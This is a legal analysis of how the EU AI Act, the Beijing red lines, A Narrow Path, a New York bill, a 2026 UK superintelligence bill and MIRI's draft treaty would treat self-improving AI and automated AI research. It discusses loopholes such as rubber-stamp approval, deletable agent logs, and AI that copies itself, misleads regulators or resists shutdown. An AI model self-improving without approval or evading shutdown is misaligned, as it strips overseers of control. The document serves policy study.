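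The AI Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models goes somewhat further. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from developing the models, and a recital mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. None of these laws comes closer to addressing recursive self-improvement. But Article 55 does not require a laboratory to declare a range of change or to wait for approval when it leaves that range. It is also uncertain how far the article covers models that a company never releases.

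### The test programs under these rules

None of the eight programs currently protects people from a machine, so none falls within the Machinery Regulation's category. The table shows how the words "self-evolving behaviour" would apply to each program if it were used in a machine's safety system, and whether its maker could declare its changes in advance.

| Program | "Self-evolving behaviour" in a safety system | "AI system" under the AI Act | Could the maker declare the changes? |
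|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating program | Not caught | Not caught | Yes |
| Self-compiling compiler | Not caught | Not caught | Yes |
| Hyperparameter tuner | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, as a range and a test |
| AutoML system | Unclear | Caught | Yes, if the options are narrow |
| AutoGPT | Unclear | Caught | Only for its fixed code and settings |
| BabyAGI (2023) | Unclear | Caught | Only for its fixed code and settings |
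| Darwin Gödel Machine | Caught | Caught, but exempt while it is only research | No, unless outside limits contain every effect |
| Laboratory research loop | Not caught, because it is not part of a machine | Its agents are caught, but the research exemption covers most of the loop | No |

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are marked unclear in the machinery column for the same reason as a safety camera, because the language model they use has weights that stay fixed after training. The tuner is marked unclear under the AI Act because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some software that only performs mathematical optimisation, and a court would have to decide whether learning from twenty trials goes beyond that.

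## The Beijing red line and A Narrow Path

Product rules barely affect a laboratory's own research. In 2024 two groups proposed bans that would apply to that research. In March, scientists meeting in Beijing called for a red line against AI systems that improve themselves without human approval and help. In October the campaign group ControlAI published A Narrow Path, a plan that would stop AI systems improving other AI systems. Neither text has legal force, and they give different results for the two most advanced test programs.

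### The line drawn in Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. One took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories of its statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for their research on neural networks; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists. On the second day they presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who reacted enthusiastically, according to the announcement *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

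IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. Under the one on self-improvement, no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". This also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Three others concern power seeking, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The last rules out systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines. The approval requirement depends on this last line, because a person who approves a change based on false information has not really approved it.

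### What counts as improving "itself"

The sentence about new AI systems covers agents that train a successor model, which a plain ban on self-modification would miss. It does not cover small experiments. Karpathy's autoresearch agent would need no permission because it worked on a model much weaker than itself, but it would need approval and help to work on its own replacement.

The word "similar" covers more than the scientists probably intended. Many coding tools now let an agent start more instances of the same model and give each a part of the job. Each instance is arguably a copy, and usually nobody approves each one.

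IDAIS did not define "improve". If the word covers an assistant that gets better at its work by storing useful notes between conversations, many commercial products cross the red line. If it covers only changes to the weights, the Darwin Gödel Machine does not improve itself, although the sentence about new systems would still cover most of the agents it produces.

The words "should be able to" make this a capability rule, and they cause more problems than "improve". For instance, whether AutoGPT can overwrite its own source code depends on a user's settings. The Darwin Gödel Machine used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, to write better scaffolds for itself, so any model of that strength can improve its own scaffold once someone supplies an archive and a benchmark. On this reading, commercially available models had already crossed the line. The words make sense only if "AI system" means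 a model together with the scaffold and permissions it actually runs with.

IDAIS wanted developers to bear the burden of showing, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. The scientists stated a purpose but left the definition to others, calling for methods to "operationalize" the lines before any system came close to crossing them.

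### Approval and assistance

The statement requires both approval and assistance. A company that owns its code and weights can approve every change in advance with one signature, but assistance is more demanding because someone has to do part of the work. On a literal reading, a laboratory that approved a fully automated research loop would still cross the red line.

The statement does not specify how much assistance is enough. The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers wrote the starting agent, chose the benchmark, paid for the computing and monitored the changes. If that counts as assistance, the system does not cross the line, and neither would an otherwise automated laboratory in which one person chose the research directions. If people must assist with each change, the system crosses the line at every iteration.

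*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) returned to this red line a year later and found the criteria for meaningful human approval still unclear. Two of its recommendations are that frontier developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, and that they protect critical software from theft by outsiders, staff and AI systems. Developers can follow both without deciding exactly when a person has approved an improvement.

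### New York's attempt to specify approval

The New York State Legislature's Assembly Bill 8195, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2023), had already set out in detail how officials might approve changes to AI. Its list of prohibited systems covers subliminal manipulation and autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but not software that changes itself. The bill would have required the operator of a licensed high-risk system to get the secretary of state's written consent before putting a modification or upgrade into use. The operator would have had to describe the change's purpose, new functions and new risks. The secretary would have had thirty business days to answer, with one possible extension, and silence would have counted as consent.

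This approver works for the state, not the laboratory, which improves on the Beijing wording. But the bill's definitions would have allowed most self-improvement. To "modify" or "upgrade" a system means altering its source code, so new weights might not count. The duty falls on a licensee who "intends" a change, which fits badly with a change that the system devises. The consent rule also exempts updates, which include any change "intended to increase the functionality, compatibility, security or performance of the system". Almost every improvement meets that description. An operator could also make any change to a version that was not yet in use.

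Under the time limit, approving every change could take far longer than making the changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 new agents in about two weeks. If its researchers had filed for each one in turn and waited the full thirty business days, the approvals would have taken 2,400 business days, or more than nine years. One application for the best agent would have taken about six weeks, but nobody outside the project would have reviewed the other 79 beforehand.

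The bill never left committee. LegiScan's *NY A08195* lists it as dead and last referred in January 2024. The same act was reintroduced in the New York State Legislature in 2025.

### A Narrow Path and "found systems"

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* is a three-phase plan for avoiding human extinction from AI. Phase 0, called Safety, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One of its conditions is "No AIs improving other AIs". Other conditions would ban systems that can escape their environment, require systems to be bounded and predictable, and require the most powerful models to be licensed.

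The wording covers successor models directly, because a successor is another AI. The word "other" is its weak point. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits a copy of itself, which is arguably another AI. But the Gödel Agent rewrites its own functions in memory as it runs, so a literal reader could say that no other AI is involved.

On its own, the condition would also cover AutoML and perhaps every tuner, so the policy for enforcing it applies only to "found systems". *A Narrow Path* summarizes these as "AI systems found via mathematical optimization", as opposed to AIs "(or any other code) written by humans". Training a neural network is a search of this kind, and it produces weights that nobody chose. A chess program is therefore at least partly found if it relies on a trained network, but not if it only follows rules a programmer wrote.

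### The forum exchange

When the authors posted the plan on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that the condition did not belong in a safety plan. The critic argued that it addressed few dangers the other conditions missed, or did so ineffectively, and that it would be "too unpopular to implement (or, alternatively, too weak to be useful)". The critic preferred a plan that cost less, relied more on reacting to problems and kept only the other three conditions.

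The authors asked whether the critic still found the rule too onerous after reading the policy in Phase 0. They wrote that because the rule was limited to found systems, it applied "only to a very small subset of all AI activities" and left "most innocuous software untouched". A reader then asked whether the definition would cover nearly all useful AI systems, such as ChatGPT, since their weights are found by gradient descent, the standard training method. If so, the reader thought, the rule was "still fairly onerous".

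The authors were right that most software is not a found system, and the reader was right that most useful AI is. But a found system breaks the rule only when it improves an AI, so someone who asks ChatGPT to plan a holiday is unaffected. The burden depends on how much of the work of building AI is now done with language models, and on what "improving" means.

### A hand-written tuner that improves a language model

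Suppose an engineer uses Optuna to choose the learning rate for further training of a language model. People wrote Optuna, but training found the model's weights, so whether a rule covers this case depends on which of the two it requires to be a found system.

The rule in *A Narrow Path* must apply only when the improver is a found system. If it were enough for the improved system to be found, the rule would ban all training, because the program that carries out gradient descent is hand-written code that improves a found system. The engineer may therefore go on using Optuna, and the rule gives a workable answer in this case.

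It works less well for similar tools. Some tuners use a statistical model whose own settings the software fits to earlier trials by mathematical optimisation, so part of the tuner is found. Read literally, the term also covers a curve that an engineer fits to early results to decide which training runs to stop. Zoph and Le's controller is clearly a found system, while a hand-written program that picked designs from the same list at random would not be one. A drafter who kept the term would have to add a minimum size or breadth of ability, or the ban could depend on whether an engineer had fitted a curve to data.

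### A language model that edits the tuning script

Now suppose the engineer's tuning script crashes, and the engineer asks a language model to repair it. The language model fixes the bug and also widens the range of learning rates the script searches. The script finds a better value in the new range, and the tuned model makes fewer errors.

The improver here is a found system, but it changed only a script, and the script did the tuning. If the rule covers only direct improvement, it does not apply here or to much of a laboratory's research loop, where agents also edit training code and leave the training to conventional software. The rule is then "too weak", as the critic says. If it also covers indirect improvement, one corrected line in a tuning script is a violation for a student as well as a frontier laboratory, and the rule becomes "too unpopular".

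The forum post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* proposes restricting AI that can modify its behaviour without a training process that has a human in the loop. This proposal has the same difficulty. The post concedes that anyone can make a closed loop by joining two systems that each lack one, and the language model and the tuner are such a pair.

The repaired script also does not fit *A Narrow Path*'s distinction between code written by humans and code found by optimisation. No human wrote the new line, and no optimisation found it, unless the training of the model that wrote it counts. A line that AlphaEvolve selects by its score comes closer to being found. This problem mattered little in 2024, but Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. An exemption for code "written by humans" may therefore not cover a laboratory's own tuning software, even if a person could have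 typed the same program.

So the reader was right about the burden on people who build AI. Limiting the rule to found systems exempts ordinary software, which few people wanted to ban, but still covers the models that engineers now use for most AI development. In fairness, A Narrow Path is a plan to hold off superintelligence for 20 years, and it is supposed to be onerous for the leading laboratories. But its rule cannot exempt the student. A threshold based on the improved model's ability would do that better than a test of how the improving system was made.

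### Enforcing the rule

A Narrow Path relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", backed by an international treaty. The regulators could stop training runs or whole projects, revoke licences permanently, remove teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. Cloud providers would have to know who their customers are and be able to shut models down.

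One commenter on the forum pointed to the plan's provision that, in an emergency, a computing provider or developer "can be called upon to shutdown the model". Whoever shut the model down would bear the cost and might hesitate, so the commenter suggested giving the regulator the shutdown switch and letting companies sue if it acted needlessly. The commenter later concluded that the plan's controls built into the chips probably served this purpose, with shutdown by the provider as a stopgap.

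Another commenter objected to the rule on AIs improving AIs, arguing that monitoring large data centres does little to stop progress in algorithms. Autoresearch supports the point, since the changes its agent found on a small model also sped up the training of a larger one. An inspector who watched only the biggest training runs would miss this work, and the finished script would not show whether a person or a model had written it. To find out, the regulator would need the agents' logs, which a developer can delete.

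### The test programs under both bans

| Program | Beijing red line | A Narrow Path |
|---|---|---|
| Self-updating program | Not caught | Not caught |
| Self-compiling compiler | Not caught | Not caught |
| Hyperparameter tuner | Not caught, because the model it tunes is not part of it | Not caught if people wrote all of it |
| AutoML system | Unclear, because its models may be new AI systems of "greater abilities" | Caught if a trained model chooses the designs |
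| AutoGPT | Unclear, because a setting decides whether it can change its own code | Caught only if a user has it improve an AI model |
| BabyAGI (2023) | Not caught | Not caught |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Caught if each change needs approval and help | Unclear, because only the scaffold improves and no optimisation of weights takes place |
| Laboratory research loop | Not caught while people approve and take part in each cycle | Caught if indirect improvement counts |

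## The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

A bill that reached the UK Parliament in September 2026 defines automated AI research by six kinds of activity and a test of how freely the AI chooses what to do. By contrast, the Beijing statement required human approval for self-improvement but left approval undefined, and A Narrow Path classified AI systems by how they came to exist. The bill's maximum penalty is life imprisonment, so small points of wording matter a great deal.

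### Origin and prospects

ControlAI, the group behind A Narrow Path, wrote the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill on 8 September 2026. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to argue for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Sobel told the Commons superintelligent AI would be "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down".

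Private members' bills like this one rarely become law. The Commons sets aside only a few Fridays a year for them, and those presented under the Ten Minute Rule usually come late in the queue. If a bill runs out of debating time, a single objection can stop it. MPs often use such bills to raise awareness of an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes. On the day Sobel presented the bill, the government refused to support it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government does not consider a ban the "right approach" but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

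Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) gives 13 November as the date for the second reading, the first debate on the bill's principles.

Ministers have since moved closer to the bill's concerns without adopting its method. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records his call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. A law based on that principle would need to define human direction, as the bill tries to do. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*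 (Breese, 2026) reports that in October the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has 42 clauses. The version Sobel presented may differ slightly, since Pinsent Masons quotes the definition of superintelligence with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities".

### What counts as AI and as superintelligence

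Clause 2 of the draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour to inputs or its surroundings "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". A language model with frozen weights qualifies, because it uses weights produced by training to respond to text its developers never saw. The definition does not require learning after release, so it avoids the dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" in EU machinery law.

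Older software is harder to classify. Optuna's developers specified how the tuner sorts its trials and picks the next value, but not which values it would pick. Optuna is therefore an AI system if "ways" means the resulting choices, but not if it means the rules. The first reading would also cover the Python interpreter, which rewrites its instructions to suit the data it processes. A court would probably read "ways" as rules, since the other reading would classify much ordinary software as AI.

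Under clause 3, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition depends on what a system can do to the state and includes no measure of intelligence. The system does not have to act alone, so one directed by a hostile government could qualify. ControlAI's earlier *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel promoted, covered systems that could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The bill drops "autonomously" and requires only the ability to damage security.

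Despite Sobel's speech, clause 3 does not mention self-improvement. A system could improve itself for years without meeting the definition, so the bill can cover that activity only through its rules on precursors.

### Three kinds of precursor

The bill separates precursors into resources, skills and accelerants, and treats each differently:

| Precursor | What the bill names | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
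| Resource | Compute, meaning capacity on chips built mainly for AI | Designated providers keep a register of customers and report their capacity |
| Skill | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers must take precautions against material improvements |
| Accelerant | Automated AI research and development | Intentional activity is a crime |

The bill treats an accelerant as an objective and a skill as something an AI system can do. It lists automated AI research only as an accelerant. Clause 29 lets the Home Secretary issue an emergency direction when a skill approaches a dangerous level, even if nobody has broken the law. But if a laboratory found that its new model could run research projects without help, this alone would not justify a direction, because the ability to do AI research is not a listed skill. The Home Secretary could add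 it by regulations, with Parliament's approval.

### The definition of automated AI research

Clause 6 defines an accelerant as a scientific or technological objective that, if achieved, would reasonably be expected to make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The objective must also be described in regulations. The bill requires the Home Secretary to include automated AI research and development in them but sets no deadline for doing so, although it sets six-month deadlines for several other duties. Until the regulations exist, nothing counts as an accelerant, so the ban has nothing to apply to.

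The bill defines automated AI research as the objective of "enabling AI systems acting with material autonomy to carry out" AI research and development "to a substantial extent". It then lists six activities that this includes:

1. forming or choosing hypotheses, architectures, training methods or experiments for AI systems;
2. designing, building, training, testing or optimising AI systems "or their components";
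3. collecting or generating data, or training signals, to improve AI systems;
4. designing or changing feedback, reward or self-correction mechanisms;
5. managing or carrying out whole research or engineering workflows;
6. designing, testing or making specialised hardware for AI.

Most systems in the research literature do at least one of these things. The hyperagent that wrote a reward function for a simulated robot falls under the fourth activity, and AlphaEvolve's simplification of a chip circuit falls under the sixth. The words "in particular" before the list mean that other activities can count too.

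The word "components" makes the definition much broader. Under clause 6, a laboratory could not defend itself by arguing that its agents improved only a data-loading routine or a memory tool, and that neither is an AI system, if the routine or tool is part of one.

None of the six activities requires gains to feed back into the AI that produced them, and the words "recursive" and "self-improvement" do not appear in the draft. The draft therefore covers both an agent that builds a weak model and never uses it again and one that trains its own replacement. Prosecutors avoid the difficult question of whether a loop is recursive, but a ban meant for a dangerous loop also applies to a great deal of work that involves no loop.

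The phrase "to a substantial extent" limits the definition according to the AI's share of the work, but the draft does not specify whether that means work on a single project or across the whole field. A student whose AI agent writes most of one training script would meet the test if it applies to a single project, but almost nobody would if it applies to the whole field. The single-project interpretation fits the list better because the listed activities include tasks as small as testing a component.

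"Substantial" is also ambiguous. In *R v Golds* (2016), a murder case, the UK Supreme Court said it can mean "more than trivial" or "important", and preferred the stronger sense for the partial defence of diminished responsibility. The prospect of a life sentence would be a reason to choose the stronger sense for AI research too.

### Material autonomy

An AI system acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the "objectives, agenda, designs or methods" of the research, and no person specified or approved those choices "in advance of each material stage of direction or design".

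Suppose an agent suggests a new way for a model to process images, and an engineer reads and approves the suggestion before the agent writes any code. The agent has influenced the design, but it lacks material autonomy because a person approved the idea. If the agent goes straight from its idea to the experiment, it has material autonomy.

The test requires more than some human involvement. On the natural reading, it is not enough for a person to choose the objective, because "those" choices are the ones the AI made. If the AI chose the methods, a person must approve the methods. A defendant could argue that the list joins its items with "or", so specifying any one of them is sufficient. Nearly every project would then be lawful, since a person almost always sets the objective.

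The words "each material stage" cause two further problems. The draft does not define a stage, and it is unclear how many approvals must be missing for an AI to count as autonomous. Suppose a project has five stages and a person approves four of the resulting designs in advance. In ordinary English, the designs were not all approved in advance, so the one omission makes the AI autonomous. But a defendant could argue that the clause covers only projects in which approval was missing at every stage. English courts are reluctant to convict on a doubtful reading of a criminal statute, so this argument has some chance of success.

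### Offences, penalties and defences

Clause 14 makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities "falling within the description" of an accelerant. The wording is awkward because an accelerant is an objective, not an activity. A court would probably read the clause as covering activities that pursue the objective. That reading would protect some users of existing tools, since a person can use an AI agent without aiming to automate AI research.

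Clause 7 also covers this conduct. It prohibits activities designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development, and clause 7(2) treats work on an accelerant as designed to facilitate it. A researcher with no interest in superintelligence could therefore commit the more serious-sounding offence. Under clause 7(3), it is no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or was a sideline to research on something else.

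Clause 18 applies the penalties in clause 17 to work on accelerants. An individual can receive up to life imprisonment. An organisation can receive a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds £180 million. A company with a turnover of £20 billion would face a fine of up to £2 billion, and a further fine of up to £2.7 million for each day the offence continued.

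The court must also order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of model weights, data, code and equipment relevant to the offence. But clause 17 limits the order to items used in, or produced by, work on a superintelligent system. A small research project has no such system, so the order might not cover any of its items.

Clause 22 extends liability to individuals who are partly responsible for someone else's offence or who take part in it. It also contains a defence for individuals, who must show all three of the following:

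- they had no intention of taking part in activities that would or might amount to an offence or contribute to one;
- they could not reasonably have known that they were doing so;
- they took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

A data-centre technician who replaced a failed chip without knowing what it was running could probably rely on this defence, but a researcher who built the system could not, because they knew what it did. The word "might" narrows the defence further, since a well-founded suspicion that a project could fall within the ban is enough to defeat it. Companies cannot use the defence.

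The burden of proof on the accused may be lighter than the draft implies. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case with a possible life sentence, most of the Law Lords thought a similar defence should require the accused only to raise credible evidence, which the prosecution would then have to disprove.

Moving the computers abroad would not necessarily avoid the ban. Clause 38 applies if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the UK. The ban could still cover a London team that designed and directed a project run on computers in the United States.

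### Three programs under clause 6

The table applies every element to particular programs to show which words determine the result. It assumes that the regulations exist and that the work takes place in the UK.

| Element | Tuning run of 200 trials | AutoGPT building a classifier | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the program an AI system? | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Does it carry out a listed activity? | Yes, it optimises an AI system | Yes, it designs, trains and tests one | Yes, it designs and tests components of one |
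| Is the objective to enable AI to do research? | Probably not | Unclear for the user | Yes |
| Does it do a substantial part? | Probably not | Yes, for this project | Yes |
| Does it determine designs or methods? | Yes, within a set range | Yes | Yes |
| Did a person specify or approve them before each material stage? | Yes, if the whole search is one stage | Yes in normal mode, no in continuous mode | No |
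| Result | Probably not caught | Unclear in continuous mode, otherwise not caught | Caught |

Suppose a student uses Optuna to choose four settings for a network that sorts photographs. Each trial takes ten minutes, so 200 trials take about 33 hours. Optuna is optimising an AI system, and it chooses every value without human approval. If each trial is a material stage, the student would have to approve a new set of values every ten minutes. If the whole search is one stage, the student approved it by starting it, and also set the range of values Optuna could try.

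The one-stage reading is more sensible, because changing a learning rate from 0.004 to 0.005 is hardly a "stage of direction or design". Even on the other reading, the student has a good argument that the objective was to build a better photo sorter, not to enable AI to do research. The Bill probably does not cover the student, but establishing that would involve a dispute over the meaning of several terms. A student who builds a new tuner so that others can automate more of their work has a weaker argument about the objective.

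Suppose a shop owner asks AutoGPT for a program that separates complaints from other emails. AutoGPT searches for advice, picks a type of model, writes a training script and runs it on 2,000 old emails. The result is poor, so it tries another type of model. The agent has done almost all the work, and if it ran in continuous mode, nobody approved its choice of method.

The case then depends on the objective. The shop owner wants tidy email and does not care who or what builds the program. On a narrow reading, tidy email is the only objective and there is no offence. On a broad reading, the objective includes the owner's chosen means, which was to let one AI system build another. A programmer who writes an extension so that AutoGPT can train models is at greater legal risk than the shop owner, because the extension's whole purpose is to enable AI to do this work.

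In normal mode, a person approves the method in advance by authorising each command. But a user who authorises the next 20 commands at once does so before the model has written them, and it is unclear whether someone can "approve" a design that doesn't exist yet.

A university team that repeated the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment in the UK would almost certainly meet the bill's definition. The result under A Narrow Path was unclear because the agents redesign only their scaffold, but the bill's words "or their components" remove that doubt. The objective is also clear, because the project's purpose is to have AI systems improve AI systems.

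The researchers specified the score to maximise, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents, but they did not specify or approve the 80 new designs. Calling the whole run a single stage would help the student with the tuner but not the researchers, because the student's range contained every possible value, while nobody could have listed a language model's designs at the start.

### A small experiment and a possible life sentence

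Clause 14 applies regardless of how much computing power a project uses or how capable the resulting model is. For example, in Karpathy's autoresearch program, an agent edits the training code of a small language model. A student who ran it overnight would be enabling an AI system to design experiments and optimise training without anyone approving each change. On the ordinary meaning of the clause, the student would commit an offence punishable by up to life in prison.

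The ban on accelerants makes no allowance for scale, though other parts of the bill do. The Home Secretary must give priority to the largest providers when designating suppliers of compute, and precautions against dangerous skills must be proportionate to the risk that a person's work creates. The ban's only requirement about the size of the danger is that an accelerant must make superintelligence significantly more likely. That requirement applies to the objective of automating AI research, so a court need not ask whether one student's project makes any difference.

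The Home Secretary probably could not use the regulations to narrow the accelerant, for example to projects above a certain amount of compute, because the bill itself defines automated AI research and requires the regulations to specify it. It would be safer for Parliament to put a threshold in the bill.

Prosecutors in England and Wales must consider whether a case is in the public interest, and they would be very unlikely to charge the student. But this is a weak safeguard for someone deciding whether to run an experiment. Many broadly worded UK offences also require the consent of the Attorney General or the Director of Public Prosecutions before a case can begin, but the draft does not.

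A frontier laboratory could do its early research on models below any threshold and apply the results to larger ones, since improvements can carry over, as autoresearch's did. The exemption would therefore have to depend on where the results are used as well as on the size of the experiment.

### Approval as a formality

A laboratory could try to comply with the bill by approving everything its agents propose. Suppose that they propose 400 experiments a day. Each morning, an employee scrolls through the list for 20 minutes, or three seconds per proposal, and approves them all. The agents have determined the agenda, designs and methods, but a natural person has approved them in advance.

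Clause 6 does not require the person to understand the proposals, to have time to read them, to have the power to refuse them or to be independent of the laboratory. An employee could ask the agents to write next month's research plan and issue it under the employee's own name, in which case a person would have "specified" it. The Darwin Gödel Machine team could easily make its own experiment lawful, because 80 designs in two weeks is about six approvals a day, and the machine would still make exactly the same changes.

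Clause 5 deals with this problem. An AI system has a dangerous skill only if it can exercise the skill "independently", but clause 5(4) treats a system as independent even if a person takes part, provided that the person's involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", that the person only supplies resources, access or execution at the system's direction, or that the person otherwise lacks meaningful control over the important steps. An employee who spends three seconds approving each proposal is a good example of nominal involvement.

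But clause 5(4) applies only "for the purposes of this section". A defendant would argue that Parliament must have intended the difference, because it discounted nominal involvement in one clause and not in the next. The argument is strong in a criminal case. The prosecution could reply that "approved" means a genuine decision, so a person who hasn't read a proposal has not approved it, and that this reading fits the bill's stated purpose of restricting precursors effectively. A court might accept this for the employee with the button, but it would still have to decide how much attention makes an approval genuine, without guidance from the text.

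The laboratory could also still be prosecuted for recklessness under clause 7(1)(b), which covers people who disregard a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. Clause 8 presumes that the risk is substantial when the work has materially improved one of the listed skills, such as hacking, as work on a successor to a frontier model often would. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have acted differently, and approving research without reading it would be evidence of that. The presumption does not apply to a project such as the Darwin Gödel Machine unless a listed skill improves, so the sign-off protects a laboratory best when its system has become better only at building AI.

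Copying the wording of clause 5(4) into clause 6 would close the gap, but it would make matters worse for people with small projects. Arguably, a student who starts a tuner and goes home has had only nominal involvement in the choice of values, and so has a user who authorises AutoGPT's next 20 commands. With a threshold in place, stricter wording would mainly affect the laboratories, which can pay people to read proposals properly.

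### Drafting slips

The most obvious mistake is in clause 6, which defines material autonomy "for the purposes of subsection (3)". The definition is itself subsection (3), so read literally, it applies only to itself. The phrase that needs defining is in subsection (2).

The errors in the references to subsections (3) and (5) come from the definition of an accelerant. Item (c) of the definition is the Home Secretary's duty to specify automated AI research, which is not part of a definition. If (c) became subsection (2), the number of every later subsection would go up by one, and the references would all be correct. Clause 5 confirms this, because it puts the equivalent duty in its own subsection (2).

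Other references have gone wrong too:

- Clause 18 sets the penalty for an offence under section 14(1), but clause 14 has no subsections.
- Clause 20 sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7), which is a duty of the Home Secretary to review an assessment. The offence is in section 13(9).
- Clause 34 relies on a definition of "reporting period" in section 36, but the definition is in section 35.
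- Clause 25 mentions duties under section 12(9), which gives the Home Secretary a power and imposes no duty on anyone.

English courts can correct such errors. In *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords held that a judge may do so when sure of three things: what the provision was meant to achieve, that the drafter failed to achieve it by mistake, and the substance of what Parliament would have enacted instead. Clause 6 easily meets this test because of clause 5. The missing subsection in clause 18 is also harmless, because clause 14 creates only one offence.

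The same judgment warns that courts may have to keep to the literal words of a criminal statute. This is most likely to prevent a court from correcting clause 20, because it would have to attach a fine to an offence that the clause does not mention. A defendant might want clause 6 corrected, however, because "material autonomy" otherwise has no definition, and a judge applying its ordinary meaning could decide that an agent was autonomous even though someone had pressed a button to approve its work. Parliament normally corrects such slips in committee, if a bill gets that far.

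### The test programs under the bill

| Program | Automated AI research under clause 6 |
|---|---|
| Self-updating program | Not caught |
| Self-compiling compiler | Not caught |
| Hyperparameter tuner | Probably not caught, if starting a search approves all of it |
| AutoML system | Unclear, because its maker may have the objective of enabling AI to design AI even if its users do not |
| AutoGPT | Not caught in normal mode; unclear in continuous mode if a user has it build an AI model |
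| BabyAGI (2023) | Not caught, unless a user has it plan AI research, because forming and prioritising hypotheses is a listed activity |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Caught, unless a person approves each design in advance |
| Laboratory research loop | Caught, unless people approve each material stage, possibly as a formality |

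## MIRI's draft international agreement

A draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, restricts certain kinds of AI research no matter who carries them out. Under the UK bill, a laboratory might escape the ban by having an employee approve its agents' plans, but that approval would make no difference under MIRI's draft. The draft also limits the size of training runs, and it does not define self-improving software.

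*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until the risks are under control, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues presented the plan again at a 2026 conference, with the same limits on training but without the text of the articles. MIRI's list of the team's publications, *Research*, includes no newer version.

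### Two versions of Article VIII

Article VIII restricts research. An older, stricter version is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The table compares that version with the November 2025 text.

| Research on | Book website | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Restricted if it improves models' abilities or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Restricted if it would "significantly" raise abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing needed |
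| Training spread over many sites | Restricted, as are methods for consumer hardware | Restricted if it would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities or is designed to evade the training limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All restricted | Restricted only if it would "materially advance toward" superintelligence |
| AI chips | Restricted if it improves their manufacture or design | The same |
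| Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No exception | Permitted, unless it advances general abilities |

The website's version would probably restrict AlphaEvolve's work on speeding up Gemini's training, because any gain in efficiency is enough, but the November version would not, because a 1 per cent saving is not dramatic. Both versions would restrict AlphaEvolve's work on a simpler circuit for a Google AI chip, since neither sets a minimum for chip improvements.

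The November wording spares small projects but is harder to apply, because it does not specify how large a gain must be. It also seems to apply to each project separately. If eleven teams each cut the computing power needed for training by 10 per cent, no single result is dramatic, but if the gains combine, they cut it by 69 per cent. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so this would be about a year's progress.

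### Controlled and banned research

In the November version, a Coalition Technical Body runs the system, and its Research Controls division classifies all restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments must monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They must prevent banned research and may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, so a lecture at a state university could break the rules. Article VIII gives no criterion for choosing between the two categories.

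Article VIII does not mention automating AI research. Governments must prevent banned research by "any entity" in their jurisdiction, so a laboratory cannot avoid the ban by showing that its AI agents did the work or that a person approved each step. This avoids the UK bill's difficult question of whether an AI system acted with material autonomy. But it also treats two people who work out a far cheaper training method on paper the same as a fully automated laboratory.

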